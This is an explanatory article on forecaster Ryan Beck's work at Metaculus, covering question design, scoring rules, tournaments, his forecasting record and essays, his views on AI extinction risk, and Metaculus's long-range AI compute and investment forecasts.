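# Ryan Beck's writing for Metaculus on AI forecasts and tournaments

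## Who is Ryan Beck, and how do Metaculus questions and tournaments work?

Ryan Beck is a forecaster, writer and former bridge engineer who became Forecasting Program Coordinator at Metaculus. Metaculus is an online platform where people give probabilities for future events and receive scores once the outcome is known. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects, and Beck has made forecasts about it and announced Metaculus contests on it.

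According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Beck has a master's degree in civil engineering from Iowa State University and worked as a bridge engineer for six years. He changed careers in 2022. He posted a job-seeker's notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In it he offered forecasting, writing and analysis, and pointed to essays he had published in the Metaculus Journal. On 19 July he added that he had accepted an offer, but he didn't name the employer. His forum profile gives his Metaculus title, so he probably started there in the second half of 2022.

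Neither biography is dated. The best dated evidence is Metaculus' *News*, where posts under his name run from March to 16 September 2025, so he was working there that September. Whether he still holds the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

### From a worry to a question

The common worry that AI is moving too fast can't be scored as a forecast, because nobody could say afterwards whether it had come true. Metaculus' *FAQ* makes the same point by contrasting a poor question, "When will the United States collapse?", with a good one about the country's score in a named freedom report for 2050.

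One way to narrow the AI worry is to ask about a particular product. INFER, another forecasting site where Beck was active, asked whether OpenAI would release a fifth generation of its GPT model to the general public in 2023. Any logged-in user can propose a question like this on Metaculus, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Most of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. Here, they would need to cover whether a model counts as the fifth generation if OpenAI gives it another name, and whether a release to a waiting list counts as a release to the general public. Some wording has a standard meaning, such as "before 1 January 2024", which means before midnight UTC at the start of that day.

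Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions. For example, a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" failed because researchers define ignition in different ways. Some AI terms have the same problem.

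A less obvious flaw is that some questions have no practical way to resolve as No. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million. A clear news report could have resolved the question as Yes, but resolving it as No would have required proof that no such loss had occurred anywhere. Experienced forecasters would notice that the question could realistically end only in Yes or cancellation, and would raise their forecasts. Metaculus therefore cancels such questions even when the event has happened. It labels a question "Annulled" when the question was flawed and "Ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear, and it scores neither.

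### From forecasts to scores

Suppose the GPT-5 question gets through all this, and three people forecast 10%, 20% and 30% in January 2023 and keep those forecasts all year. They would have to reaffirm them periodically, because by default a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime, or about five weeks here. The Community Prediction is the median of each person's latest forecast, with more recent forecasts given more weight. Leaving the weights aside, it would be 20%. If the person at 30% withdrew in June, it would drop to 15% from then on, but the earlier record would not change. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor everyone else.

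OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2023, so an administrator would settle the question as No. Each person's score then depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main versions. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the right answer, so 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and all participants' Peer scores sum to zero.

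| Forecast for GPT-5 in 2023 | Baseline score if No | Baseline score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 | +18 |
| 20% | +68 | −132 | +1 |
| 30% | +48 | −74 | −19 |

The person at 10% scores best here, but would have lost many points if the event had happened. Because of that penalty, someone who believes the probability is 20% can expect about +28 points (0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132) by entering 20%, but only about +21 by entering 10%. Statisticians call such a rule "proper" because, on average, nobody gains by reporting anything except what they believe.

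### What a tournament adds

A forecasting tournament ranks forecasters on one leaderboard across a set of related questions, usually with prize money and often with an outside partner who wants the answers. Metaculus' *Biosecurity Tournament* (2022) had 38 questions and a $25,000 prize pool. It ran until January 2025, and its partners were the non-profit Guarding Against Pandemics and the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

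Prizes can create a problem because finishing in the top few places is a different goal from being accurate, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) pointed out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They simulated a perfect forecaster in a five-question tournament against 30 others, under the scoring Metaculus then used. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts, and 17.3% of the time when deliberately distorting two of the five. With ten or more questions, most of the advantage from distorting any one forecast disappeared.

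Metaculus changed the payout in March 2024. It now adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, squares the total and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares, so two people with totals of 100 and 50 would split a pool 80 to 20. Prizes no longer drop sharply between third place and fourth, which removes much of the reason to gamble. Metaculus calls the method only "essentially proper", and only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

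The other problem is that forecasters have a reason to keep their reasoning private, since explaining a good idea in the comments helps competitors. Sempere and Lawsen describe a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress whose organisers ended up requiring at least three comments from each participant, and they quote a top-ten forecaster who had started commenting less because "it's better for me not to share." This matters more for AI than for, say, an election, because a policymaker learns very little from a probability about AI without the reasoning behind it. One remedy is to pay for the reasoning separately, and in August 2025 Beck announced $5,000 in prizes for comments in the AI Pathways Tournament.

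That announcement is also typical of Beck's job, as far as the public record shows. In a hiring notice, Metaculus describes two related posts, a program director with a "penchant for relationship-building" and an analyst who manages projects, but Beck's duties have to be inferred from what he publishes. On Metaculus's news page, he announced new questions in a $15,000 tournament on the US presidency, a $7,500 contest called Market Pulse and an AI Diffusion Index to track AI's spread through society. He also handled some of the correspondence. On Bluesky, Metaculus (2025) reposted a message from a contestant whom Beck had just emailed about their winnings and 31st-place finish in one phase of the Biosecurity Tournament.

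Beck's September 2025 post reported that Pro Forecasters expected steady funding for two US science agencies. Pro Forecasters are people whom Metaculus selects for past accuracy and pays to forecast and explain their reasoning. To qualify, they need at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience and a habit of writing clear comments. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025), to which five of them contributed, is an example of their work. It gives a central estimate of 721 US measles cases in 2026, with a 50% interval of 306 to 1,572, and explains the reasoning in a few paragraphs. Beck wrote the funding post, but the forecasts in it are the Pro Forecasters' and not necessarily his own.

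### Brier scores and Beck's own record

Beck's personal forecasts are easiest to examine on INFER, which used a different measure, the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction averaged 0.108 on all Metaculus questions that resolved in 2021.

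Squared probabilities are awkward to read, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds suggest taking the square root of the score and subtracting it from one in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A score of 0.04 then becomes 80%, and 0.25 becomes 50%.

A raw Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were, so INFER reported a relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's on the same question. In the GPT-5 example, the person at 10% has a Brier score of 0.01 and the combined forecast of 20% has 0.04, so the relative score is −0.03. "Lower is better," according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Archive*, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd.

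The site has closed permanently, and only that archive remains. The site began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and was renamed the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2024. Beck's archived profile shows 289 comments and 902 forecasts on 96 questions.

The profile also shows him in 38th place with a relative score of −0.183633. That rank is for the season then running, in which he had made five forecasts on five questions, not for the 902 forecasts. Five of his scores from January to May 2024 add up to exactly that total. Four are close to zero, so the rank depends on one good forecast, which scored −0.186002 on a question about whether anyone would attack an Iranian nuclear or missile facility. Around that time, Beck entered 17% on what looks like the same question and wrote that he was staying above the crowd because tensions in the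 region were high.

His technology scores are more varied. The RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded a better-than-crowd result on Nvidia's failed bid for the chip designer Arm, and a slightly worse one on the revenue of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. A selection:

| Question | Relative Brier score |
|---|---|
| Will the US have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022? | −0.150 |
| Share of US news articles on AI that concern privacy and security, second half of 2021 | −0.114 |
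| Value of US chip exports to China, 2022 | −0.093 |
| Share of highly cited US AI papers with a Defense Department grant, 2021 | −0.078 |
| US job postings that require machine learning skills, second half of 2021 | −0.066 |
| Will Nvidia acquire Arm by 31 March 2022? | −0.040 |
| Will OpenAI release GPT-5 to the public in 2023? | +0.003 |
| Ratio of Chinese to US highly cited AI papers, 2021 | +0.003 |
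| SMIC's share of revenue from 28-nanometre or smaller chips, second half of 2021 | +0.010 |
| Value of Chinese chip imports, 2022 | +0.038 |

Most of these scores favour Beck, but they cover only ten questions, half of them about the same year. The GPT-5 score is so close to zero that we can learn almost nothing from it, except perhaps that his forecast stayed slightly above the crowd's for an event that didn't happen. The scores furthest from zero that the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded for his 2021 season were on questions unrelated to technology, about who would sit on the Chinese Communist Party's top committee. He scored −0.526 on one politician and about +0.24 on each of two others.

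Another reason for caution is that the version of the scoring rule Foretell used in 2021 was not proper, as Sempere and Lawsen proved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and resolves as No. If the event happens, the question closes early and those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who enters p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore has an expected score of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest at p ≈ 0.74, so someone who believes the chance is 10% does best by entering 74%. Metaculus avoids this by counting the time after an early resolution as zeros in the average.

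At least one of the questions Beck forecast on was of this kind. It asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. Sempere and Lawsen quote a comment on it from another forecaster, who said he would get a lot of points if the answer was Yes, and that a No would come so many years later that he wouldn't care by then. The question closed early, in September 2023, and Beck scored +0.015, slightly worse than the crowd. If others had inflated their probabilities for the reason that forecaster gave, an honest forecast would have scored worse than theirs.

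## What has Beck written, and what does he say about AI risk?

Beck has published at least one essay about AI under his name, but most of what we know about his views on its risks comes from a few comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He guessed that AI was much more likely to improve people's lives than to wipe everyone out, but still thought a small risk of extinction was worth reducing. The comments are several years old and some were tentative, so they may not match what he thinks now.

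Beck published the essay *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence* on Metaculus on 14 October 2022. It is about AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. His other signed work includes essays for the Metaculus Journal and some science fiction. Lawfare has a contributor page for him, but it contains only a short biography.

### An essay with forecasts in it

In a notice for writers, Metaculus called the Journal's pieces "fortified essays", long educational essays backed by testable predictions. The writer inserts live Metaculus questions where the argument depends on future events. Readers who disagree can enter their own forecasts, and anyone can check later who was right. Metaculus published Journal essays on cancer treatment, weight-loss drugs and whether people can trust AI systems that don't explain their decisions.

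Beck's best-documented example is about nuclear war. Beck was a winner of the Szilard Fortified Essay Contest, which asked for essays on long-term nuclear risks, with his piece for Metaculus, *Reducing Nuclear Risk Through Improved US-China Relations*. It uses forecasts from December 2021, all of them Community Predictions and not Beck's own numbers:

| Question | Community Prediction |
|---|---|
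| China has at least 420 nuclear weapons before 2024 | 68% |
| Deadly clash between China and India before 2024 | 39% |
| Deadly clash between China and Taiwan before 2024 | 21% |
| Deadly clash between China and the US before 2024 | 8% |
| War between China and the US by 2035 | 22% |

If the two-year risk of a clash with India stayed at 39%, the chance of at least one clash in ten years would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. Beck gives a similar figure, but he doubts that the forecasters meant their estimate to be extended over ten years. He thinks they saw the tension as temporary.

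Beck concentrates on the US, even though it has the lowest risk of a clash in the table, mainly because its ties to China's neighbours could draw it into a war that starts with one of them. It has a defence treaty with Japan, it might defend Taiwan, and its relationship with India is improving. He also expects his readers to have more influence on American policy than on Chinese or Indian policy.

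Beck proposes ending the trade war, which began when President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. He argues that Americans pay most of the cost of those tariffs and have got little in return, so the US could cut them without asking China for anything. Better relations would make it slightly more likely that the two governments would handle a crisis through diplomacy. He admits that a president who did this might look weak, anger protected industries and give up some bargaining power. But he thinks the other disputes are harder to resolve, and he says the US shouldn't back down on human rights, for example.

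The forecasts support the first half of this argument much better than the second. They suggest that war is a serious possibility, but none of the essay's seven questions covers whether lower tariffs would make it less likely. To test that, Metaculus would need two forecasts, one for the risk of war if the US cuts tariffs and one for the risk if it doesn't. Hu, Kamel and Story (2026), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, report a pair like this for a different policy. Their forecasters put the chance of a US-China nuclear exchange by 2030 at 3.4% if the US deploys nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1% if it doesn't. That gap doesn't prove that deployment would raise the risk, because the US would be more likely to deploy weapons if relations were already getting worse.

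The 22% forecast for war may also have been too high. Metaculus users later gave a US-China war before 2050 only a 15% chance, according to a related forecast on the page for *US China war by 2035*, which MetaculusOutlooks and TomL opened in 2021. War should be more likely over a longer period, so unless the two questions define war differently, the forecasters have become less worried.

### The argument over Taiwan

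When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that Beck had chosen an easy problem over the important one. Barnett thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, followed by American intervention, was plausibly the most likely start of a third world war, and that tariffs mattered much less. Beck had written that there was "little room for improvement" on Taiwan. Barnett drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that because the US deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, a new president could change the risk of war just by taking a different attitude.

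Beck agreed that the trade war mattered little by comparison. He defended the choice by arguing that cutting tariffs would probably be good even if it did nothing about nuclear risk, while any clear policy on Taiwan could backfire. If the US promised to defend the island, Taiwan might provoke China, and if the US promised to stay out, China might invade. Barnett replied that this was a bit like doubting an essay's thesis 12 hours before the deadline and fixing the formatting instead.

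Beck then also conceded that his view that there was little room to improve policy on Taiwan "could be way off base", and said he should have called Taiwan a highly complex issue he wasn't equipped to do justice to. He remained sceptical that a much better policy existed, but asked Barnett to send him any persuasive proposals. Barnett accepted that the trade war was a sensible topic if the aim was quick, practical advice.

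Barnett seems right about Taiwan's importance. Beck himself writes that the risk of a US-China war depends greatly on countries like Taiwan, so leaving Taiwan aside omits much of the danger. But a small improvement that a government can make may be worth more than a large one that nobody knows how to make. Beck never estimates, though, how much his small improvement would reduce the risk.

Others doubted that it was even easy. One commenter guessed that ending the tariffs might cut President Biden's chance of re-election by 1 to 5%, and that a Biden defeat could harm relations with China more than the tariffs did. The commenter also pointed out that the two countries had kept cooperating on climate change, which Beck later called a good example. Another commenter, Stefan Schubert, wanted better evidence on the cost of the tariffs than a 2019 survey of economists. He cited an estimate that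 the tariffs had lowered welfare by only 0.01% in the US and 0.09% in China. Beck found a study in which American firms and consumers bore almost the whole cost, but he wasn't sure the two results measured the same thing. They measure different things, because Americans can pay all of a tariff while the country as a whole loses little, since their own government collects the money.

In a later discussion, Beck wrote that the independence of about 25 million people in Taiwan might not be worth the risk of billions dying in a nuclear war. But he also worried that giving in to threats over Taiwan would encourage more threats elsewhere.

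### When the past is a poor guide

On 12 July 2023, the Journal published another article by Beck, *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, as part of a series in which Pro Forecasters explain their methods. According to an introductory note, he was then fifth on INFER's all-time leaderboard. A base rate is how common something is in a group, or how often it has happened before, and experienced forecasters usually start from one.

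Beck argues that people use the term for two different things. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea has tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past 50 years, 5% may be a good first guess for next year, but it isn't the true probability, because missile tests aren't random draws and their timing depends largely on politics.

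Forecasters also have to decide which past events to count. To estimate the chance of a civil war in the US, they could count all civil wars or only those in similar countries. A narrower group is more relevant but has fewer cases. Beck suggests they could try several groups and combine the results.

Beck advises moving far from the base rate only when the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. For example, US inflation exceeded 5% in 15 of the 73 years before the Covid-19 pandemic, but in none of the last 30 of those years. Those records suggest a chance of between 0% and 20% for any one year, but most of those years had nothing like a global pandemic. Inflation then rose sharply, and Beck admits that he relied too much on base rates and missed it.

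The essay isn't about AI, but AI catastrophes are an extreme case of the same problem. There are no past ones to count, so forecasters have to choose what else to compare them with, and the choice can change their forecasts a lot.

### Five poisoned pills

In his most direct comment on AI risk, Beck said it was a misconception that people who want to reduce it all think AI will probably wipe out humanity this century. He wrote that crowd forecasts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at about 5% and of extinction at about 2.5%. He thought even those risks were worth reducing, and asked how willing the reader would be to take a random pill from a pile of 100 if 5 were poison. He added that the risk was higher over longer periods.

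The comment reads like a short pitch to newcomers. In a follow-up note, Beck suggested improving it by adding forecasts from prominent AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, if they had made any. Based on its place among his other comments, Beck wrote the comment between late February and mid-July 2022.

Beck didn't say which crowd the two figures came from, and he gave no figures of his own. He has been more willing to give estimates on other subjects, as in a write-up for a forum contest, where he estimated an 80% chance that genetic scores for IQ would reach 40% predictive power and a 30% chance that they would reach 80%.

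The pill analogy is useful against the view that 5% is too small to matter, since almost nobody would take one of the pills. But it overstates each person's risk, because many people could survive a catastrophe. Suppose the 5% includes the 2.5% for extinction, and that a catastrophe short of extinction would kill a tenth of humanity. The average person's risk of dying would then be 2.5% + (2.5% × 0.1), or 2.75%. That is a little under three deadly pills in a hundred, and most people would still refuse to take one.

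A bigger problem is that the pills have no benefits. A person loses nothing by refusing one, whereas giving up AI might mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth. People do accept operations with a 5% risk of death when the illness is bad enough. Beck's conclusion that the risk is worth trying to reduce also depends partly on whether particular safety projects would work, and the pill comparison provides no evidence about that.

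### Would slowing AI down do harm?

Beck raised the question of benefits himself around the same time, in reply to a post by a forum user called Joshc. His "wild guess" was that AI had a significantly higher chance of improving human well-being than of causing extinction. He wrote that care made sense, but that slowing AI would also delay the good outcomes, and that he hadn't seen much discussion of that downside.

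Joshc wasn't sure how Beck's idea applied to the post, so Beck rephrased it, saying he was wondering what would happen if effective altruists had never got involved in AI, since work on safety might slow research down. He called this a "less-than-half-baked idea" and said he was having trouble thinking of cases where their involvement would make things worse overall.

He may have given up too quickly. If AI would bring a thousand good years and a safety effort delayed them by ten, the delay would lose about 1% of the benefit. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly one percentage point, and with a longer future an even smaller reduction would be enough. But an 80-year-old may not live through the delay and could lose nearly everything. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how much weight we give to future generations compared with people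 alive today.

In the same exchange, Beck objected that giving extinction a value of zero seemed to hide how bad it was. He accepted Joshc's reply that the zero point doesn't affect any decision as long as the gaps between outcomes keep the same proportions. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

### Bets that happen only once

Some time after July 2022, Beck asked why effective altruists use expected value to decide on "one off" bets. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Beck's example, spending a lot of money reduces the risk of extinction over the next century from 5% to 4%. In a population of eight billion, that saves 80 million lives on average, but there is a 99% chance that the money makes no difference. Beck's understanding was that averages matter because of the law of large numbers,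 which says that results settle near the average over many repeated bets, but humanity can't repeat this bet.

Howie Lempel, another forum user, pointed him to a series on expected utility by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The standard reply is that the case for expected utility doesn't depend on a gamble being repeated. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between single gambles follow a few consistency rules acts as if they give each outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the gamble with the highest average utility. One of the rules is that someone who would rather visit France than Spain should also prefer a coin toss between visiting France and staying at home to one between visiting Spain and staying at home.

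This matters even for a one-time bet. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a 1% chance of saving eight billion. If saving nobody counts as zero, they are consistent only if they value saving eight billion people less than 100 times as much as saving 1,000, which few people would say they do.

The reply answers Beck's point about repetition but leaves other doubts. The theorem doesn't require anyone to value eight billion lives exactly eight million times as much as 1,000, so it supports maximising expected utility, but not necessarily the expected number of lives. Some philosophers also reject the rule in the France and Spain example because they think it can be reasonable to care specially about avoiding the worst outcome. And nobody can measure whether a grant lowers extinction risk by one percentage point or by a millionth of one.

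### AI pieces by other people

Other people wrote several Metaculus pieces on AI that are easy to mistake for Beck's. Will Aldred wrote the 2023 AI Pathways report, although Beck announced the comment prizes for the 2025 tournament of the same name. Molly Hickman and Tom Liptay wrote *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* (2025), about a contest between AI forecasting bots at the end of 2024. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy, the funder that had commissioned the forecasts, reviewed an earlier contest in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). According to Metaculus, Jared Leibowitch wrote the piece about legal rights for AIs in the Journal series that includes Beck's essay on base rates.

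The user ege_erdil came closest to the subject of Beck's 2022 essay, with two prize-winning essays on AI and economic growth. According to Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, ege_erdil used a growth model in one essay to estimate that the economy would change radically about three months after advanced AI came into wide use. In the other, ege_erdil argued that AI progress was not yet strong enough evidence to expect economic growth to speed up soon. Another winner, marius.hobbhahn, found that Metaculus forecasters expected a slow transition when asked about the economy or science in general, but a fast one when asked about transformative AI directly.

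Between February and May 2026, Metaculus published several posts about its AI forecasting benchmark from the accounts BenWilson, fabimax, gracemclain and deger.

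## What did Metaculus's 100-year report forecast about AI?

Metaculus's forecasters expected AI investment and computing power to keep growing quickly, and many thought AI would transform the economy by mid-century or later. So far, their largest error has been underestimating how much computation companies would use to train a single AI model by 2025. Metaculus published the forecasts in *Forecasting Our World in Data* on 1 February 2023, under the account MetaculusOutlooks.

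The report names no individual authors and doesn't mention Beck. His only documented link to it is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum explaining one of its design choices. He had probably joined Metaculus by then and may have done more, but we can't treat any of these forecasts as his.

### Thirty measures and five dates

Our World in Data is a website that charts long-run trends in subjects such as health, poverty and technology. Its staff and Metaculus chose 30 measures and asked what each would be in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122 (1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years after 2022). They preferred global measures with regularly updated data.

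The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt weeks after the tournament opened. When a forum user asked whether the prizes were safe, Metaculus promised that the winners would get them.

Anyone could enter the public tournament, which covered all 30 measures. Metaculus had more than 2,000 forecasters at the time, but an average of only 19 people answered each question. Separately, about 20 Pro Forecasters answered 20 of the questions, with at least ten Pros on each, and explained their reasoning in writing. The report gives the median of the Pros' forecasts and, for the public, the Metaculus Prediction, which, unlike the Community Prediction, puts more weight on people with better records.

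Written explanations were important to Our World in Data, the partner. It later described its forecasting projects as "good first experiments", but said some of its staff were sceptical, largely because forecasts often come without a clear justification. Of the $20,000 in prizes, $16,000 was for accuracy in 2023 and 2025. The other $4,000 was for good comments on the later dates, because forecasts reaching as far as 2122 could not be scored soon enough to pay forecasters for accuracy.

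### Computing power and investment

Three of the measures directly concern AI: the speed of the fastest supercomputer in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations per second), the total number of calculations in the largest AI training run, and yearly investment in AI companies. The forecasts in this table come from an AI model's transcription of the report, so they may contain small errors.

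| Measure | Year | Pros' median | Public forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer (exaflops) | 2023 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.19 |
| | 2025 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.81 |
| Largest training run (10²⁴ calculations) | 2023 | 6.5 | 13 | at least 20 |
| | 2025 | 29 | 66 | about 500 |
| AI investment (billions of 2021 dollars) | 2023 | 195 | 282 | 168 |
| | 2025 | 340 | 489 | about 490 |

The supercomputer forecasts were too high. In 2022 the fastest machine was Frontier, at 1.1 exaflops. One Pro assumed that the record would grow by a factor of 1.53 a year, its average since 2011, which gives 1.1 × 1.53³, or about 3.9 exaflops, for 2025. For the upper end of the range (the 75th percentile), the same Pro used the average since 1993, a factor of 1.74, which gives 5.8 exaflops. But according to Wikipedia's *List of fastest computers*, the record in 2025 was El Capitan's 1.809 exaflops, which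 means it had grown by only about 18% a year since 2022.

The forecasters' reasoning was better than their median forecast. They named El Capitan and another American machine, Aurora, as the likely leaders. One Pro noted that the roughly 2 exaflops planned for them was a theoretical peak they probably wouldn't reach in tests. The Pros also thought a much larger American machine was unlikely to be running by 2025. These reasons suggest a record of about 2 exaflops, half their median, so the forecasters probably gave past growth too much weight.

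They also expected the race to build AI to bring more money into supercomputers. It did, but most of that money went into private data centres. The figures in Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* (2026) come from the TOP500 list, which ranks machines on a standard test. AI companies mostly don't enter their machines, so someone could have correctly predicted the AI boom and still got this question wrong.

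The forecasters made the opposite mistake about training runs. The Pros expected the largest run to grow 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every ten months, for at least the next few years. They thought growth might slow if developers ran out of data or money, and might speed up if AI began to improve itself.

OpenAI released GPT-4 six weeks after the report came out. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, three times the Pros' median for 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra, which followed that December, probably took more. By 2025 the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is 17 times the Pros' median and nearly 8 times the public forecast. Developers often keep these numbers secret, so many of the figures in Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable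 AI models* are Epoch AI's estimates. But even if the Grok 4 estimate were twice the true figure, both forecasts would still be far too low. In the forecasters' defense, the questions opened in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush of spending.

The investment forecasts look better. The Pros disagreed about the near future because some expected AI's promise to attract money while others worried about a recession. Investment had already fallen from $276.1 billion in 2021 to $189.6 billion in 2022, according to figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index cited in Quartz's *Annual corporate investment in AI is 13 times greater*, but Stanford published those figures after Metaculus's report.

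Metaculus later displayed a 2023 figure of $168.2 billion beside a related question by will_aldred and elifland (2023), *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI*. This is almost certainly the official outcome, because Stanford's total for 2023 was $189.2 billion, or about $168 billion in 2021 dollars. Stanford's 2025 total of about $582 billion is roughly $490 billion in 2021 dollars.

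The public forecast for investment in 2025 was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. The public expected investment to grow by a factor of 1.7 between 2023 and 2025, and it grew by a factor of 2.9. The public's estimate for 2023 was also much too high, and the two errors cancelled out. The Pros expected similar growth from a more accurate starting point, so their forecast was about 30% too low.

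The result also depends on what counts as investment. Our World in Data explains that the corporate total includes mergers and acquisitions, public share offerings and minority stakes as well as private investment. In 2025, private investment alone was about $290 billion in 2021 dollars, and by that measure even the Pros' forecast was too high.

### How AI might change the other measures

Many forecasters also expected AI to affect the outcomes of questions that don't mention it. For income per person in 2032, the most common forecast was business as usual, although some expected automation to raise growth. By 2052, they thought there could be a modest "take-off". Some expected the world's average income to reach about $60,000 a year by then, which would require growth of 4.2% a year for three decades.

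Metaculus's 100-year report forecast that US output per hour of work would rise even faster than income per person in the long run, because people would work fewer hours. In the short run, it predicted that remote work and AI tools would help productivity grow about 2.5% a year, compared with 1.07% in 2015–2019. It also forecast that by 2052 machines would do most simple tasks and help with the complex ones.

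They saw three main possibilities for poverty in the more distant future: the existing trend could continue, AI smarter than people could end poverty, or the rich and powerful could keep the benefits and leave most people poorer. They also listed AI accidents, nuclear war and engineered diseases among the dangers that could sharply reduce the world's population by 2052.

A few forecasts for 2122 were extraordinary. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* mentions economic growth of up to 40% a year, which it says would make output per person 78,000 times what it is now. That calculation must be wrong, because a century of 40% growth would multiply output by about 400 trillion. A 78,000-fold rise needs only about 12% a year.

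The report's opening summary describes a much less dramatic 2122, in which most economies are about as advanced as Scandinavia's are today. But in their comments on the cost of reading a human genome, the Pros were confident that by then artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, would have existed for decades and drastically changed human life.

These two pictures are hard to reconcile. Even without AGI, ordinary growth of 2% a year would raise the average income from about $17,500 to more than $120,000 in a century. That is well above Scandinavian incomes today. The summary probably combines comments from people with very different expectations, so it may describe a future that none of them predicted.

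### Leaving out extinction and collapse

When Metaculus posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought the forecasts looked too confident. The charts show the middle half of each forecast, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The reader had expected this range to become much wilder by 2122 and to include either doom or utopia.

In a comment about the report, Beck pointed out that only the questions on GDP and total population allowed for extinction or extreme economic collapse, a choice meant to make the forecasts easier to interpret. He added that this might explain some of the confidence, "though it also might not!"

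If humanity died out or lost its developed society before one of the dates, Metaculus would resolve the other questions as Ambiguous and score nobody. To count as losing developed society, the population would have to fall below 5% of its peak, or world GDP below $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of its 2021 level. A war that killed half of humanity would not be enough by itself, so forecasters still had to allow for many lesser catastrophes.

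The report's appendix uses terrorism to explain the rule. Someone who forecasts no deaths from terrorism in 2122 might expect either world peace or extinction, and nobody could tell which from the number.

Here is an invented example of how the rule affects a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some measure will be zero in 2122 if civilisation collapses, and that otherwise it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150.

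| Chance of collapse included | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (collapse excluded) | 75 | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| 16% | 61 | 90 | 120 | 60 |
| 30% | 0 | 79 | 114 | 114 |

In the second row, collapse accounts for the lowest 16 percentage points of the forecast. The other 84 are spread evenly between 50 and 150. Reaching the 25th percentile takes 9 of those points, so it falls at 50 + 100 × 9/84, or about 61. If the chance of collapse is 30%, collapse fills the whole bottom quarter, so the band extends down to zero.

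The 16% figure comes from the report's population question, where forecasters gave that chance of fewer than 500 million people being alive in 2122. If they assumed a similar chance of collapse on the other questions, excluding it would have narrowed the bands only a little, so Beck was right to be cautious. His explanation also addresses only half of the reader's complaint, because the rule excludes doom but still allows most kinds of utopia.

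Metaculus also counted it as extinction if nearly everyone merged with machines, or changed their genes so much that they could no longer have children with people from 2022. The 16% forecast for extinction may therefore include some futures that the forecasters would have welcomed. The forecasters also didn't divide the 16% by cause, so we can't use it as an estimate of the risk from AI.

Another reader was disappointed that most questions left out collapse, and said the scenarios read like "the future will be awesome". That is a fair criticism of the opening summary, which calls 2122 "a time of great advancement and possibility" and never mentions the outcome to which forecasters gave a 16% chance.

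### The forecasts for 2032 and later

Nobody can score the longer forecasts yet. The last part of Metaculus' *What will be the speed (in FLOPS) of the fastest supercomputer* (2022) is due to resolve on 2 April 2123, and the last part of Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) is due a month later.

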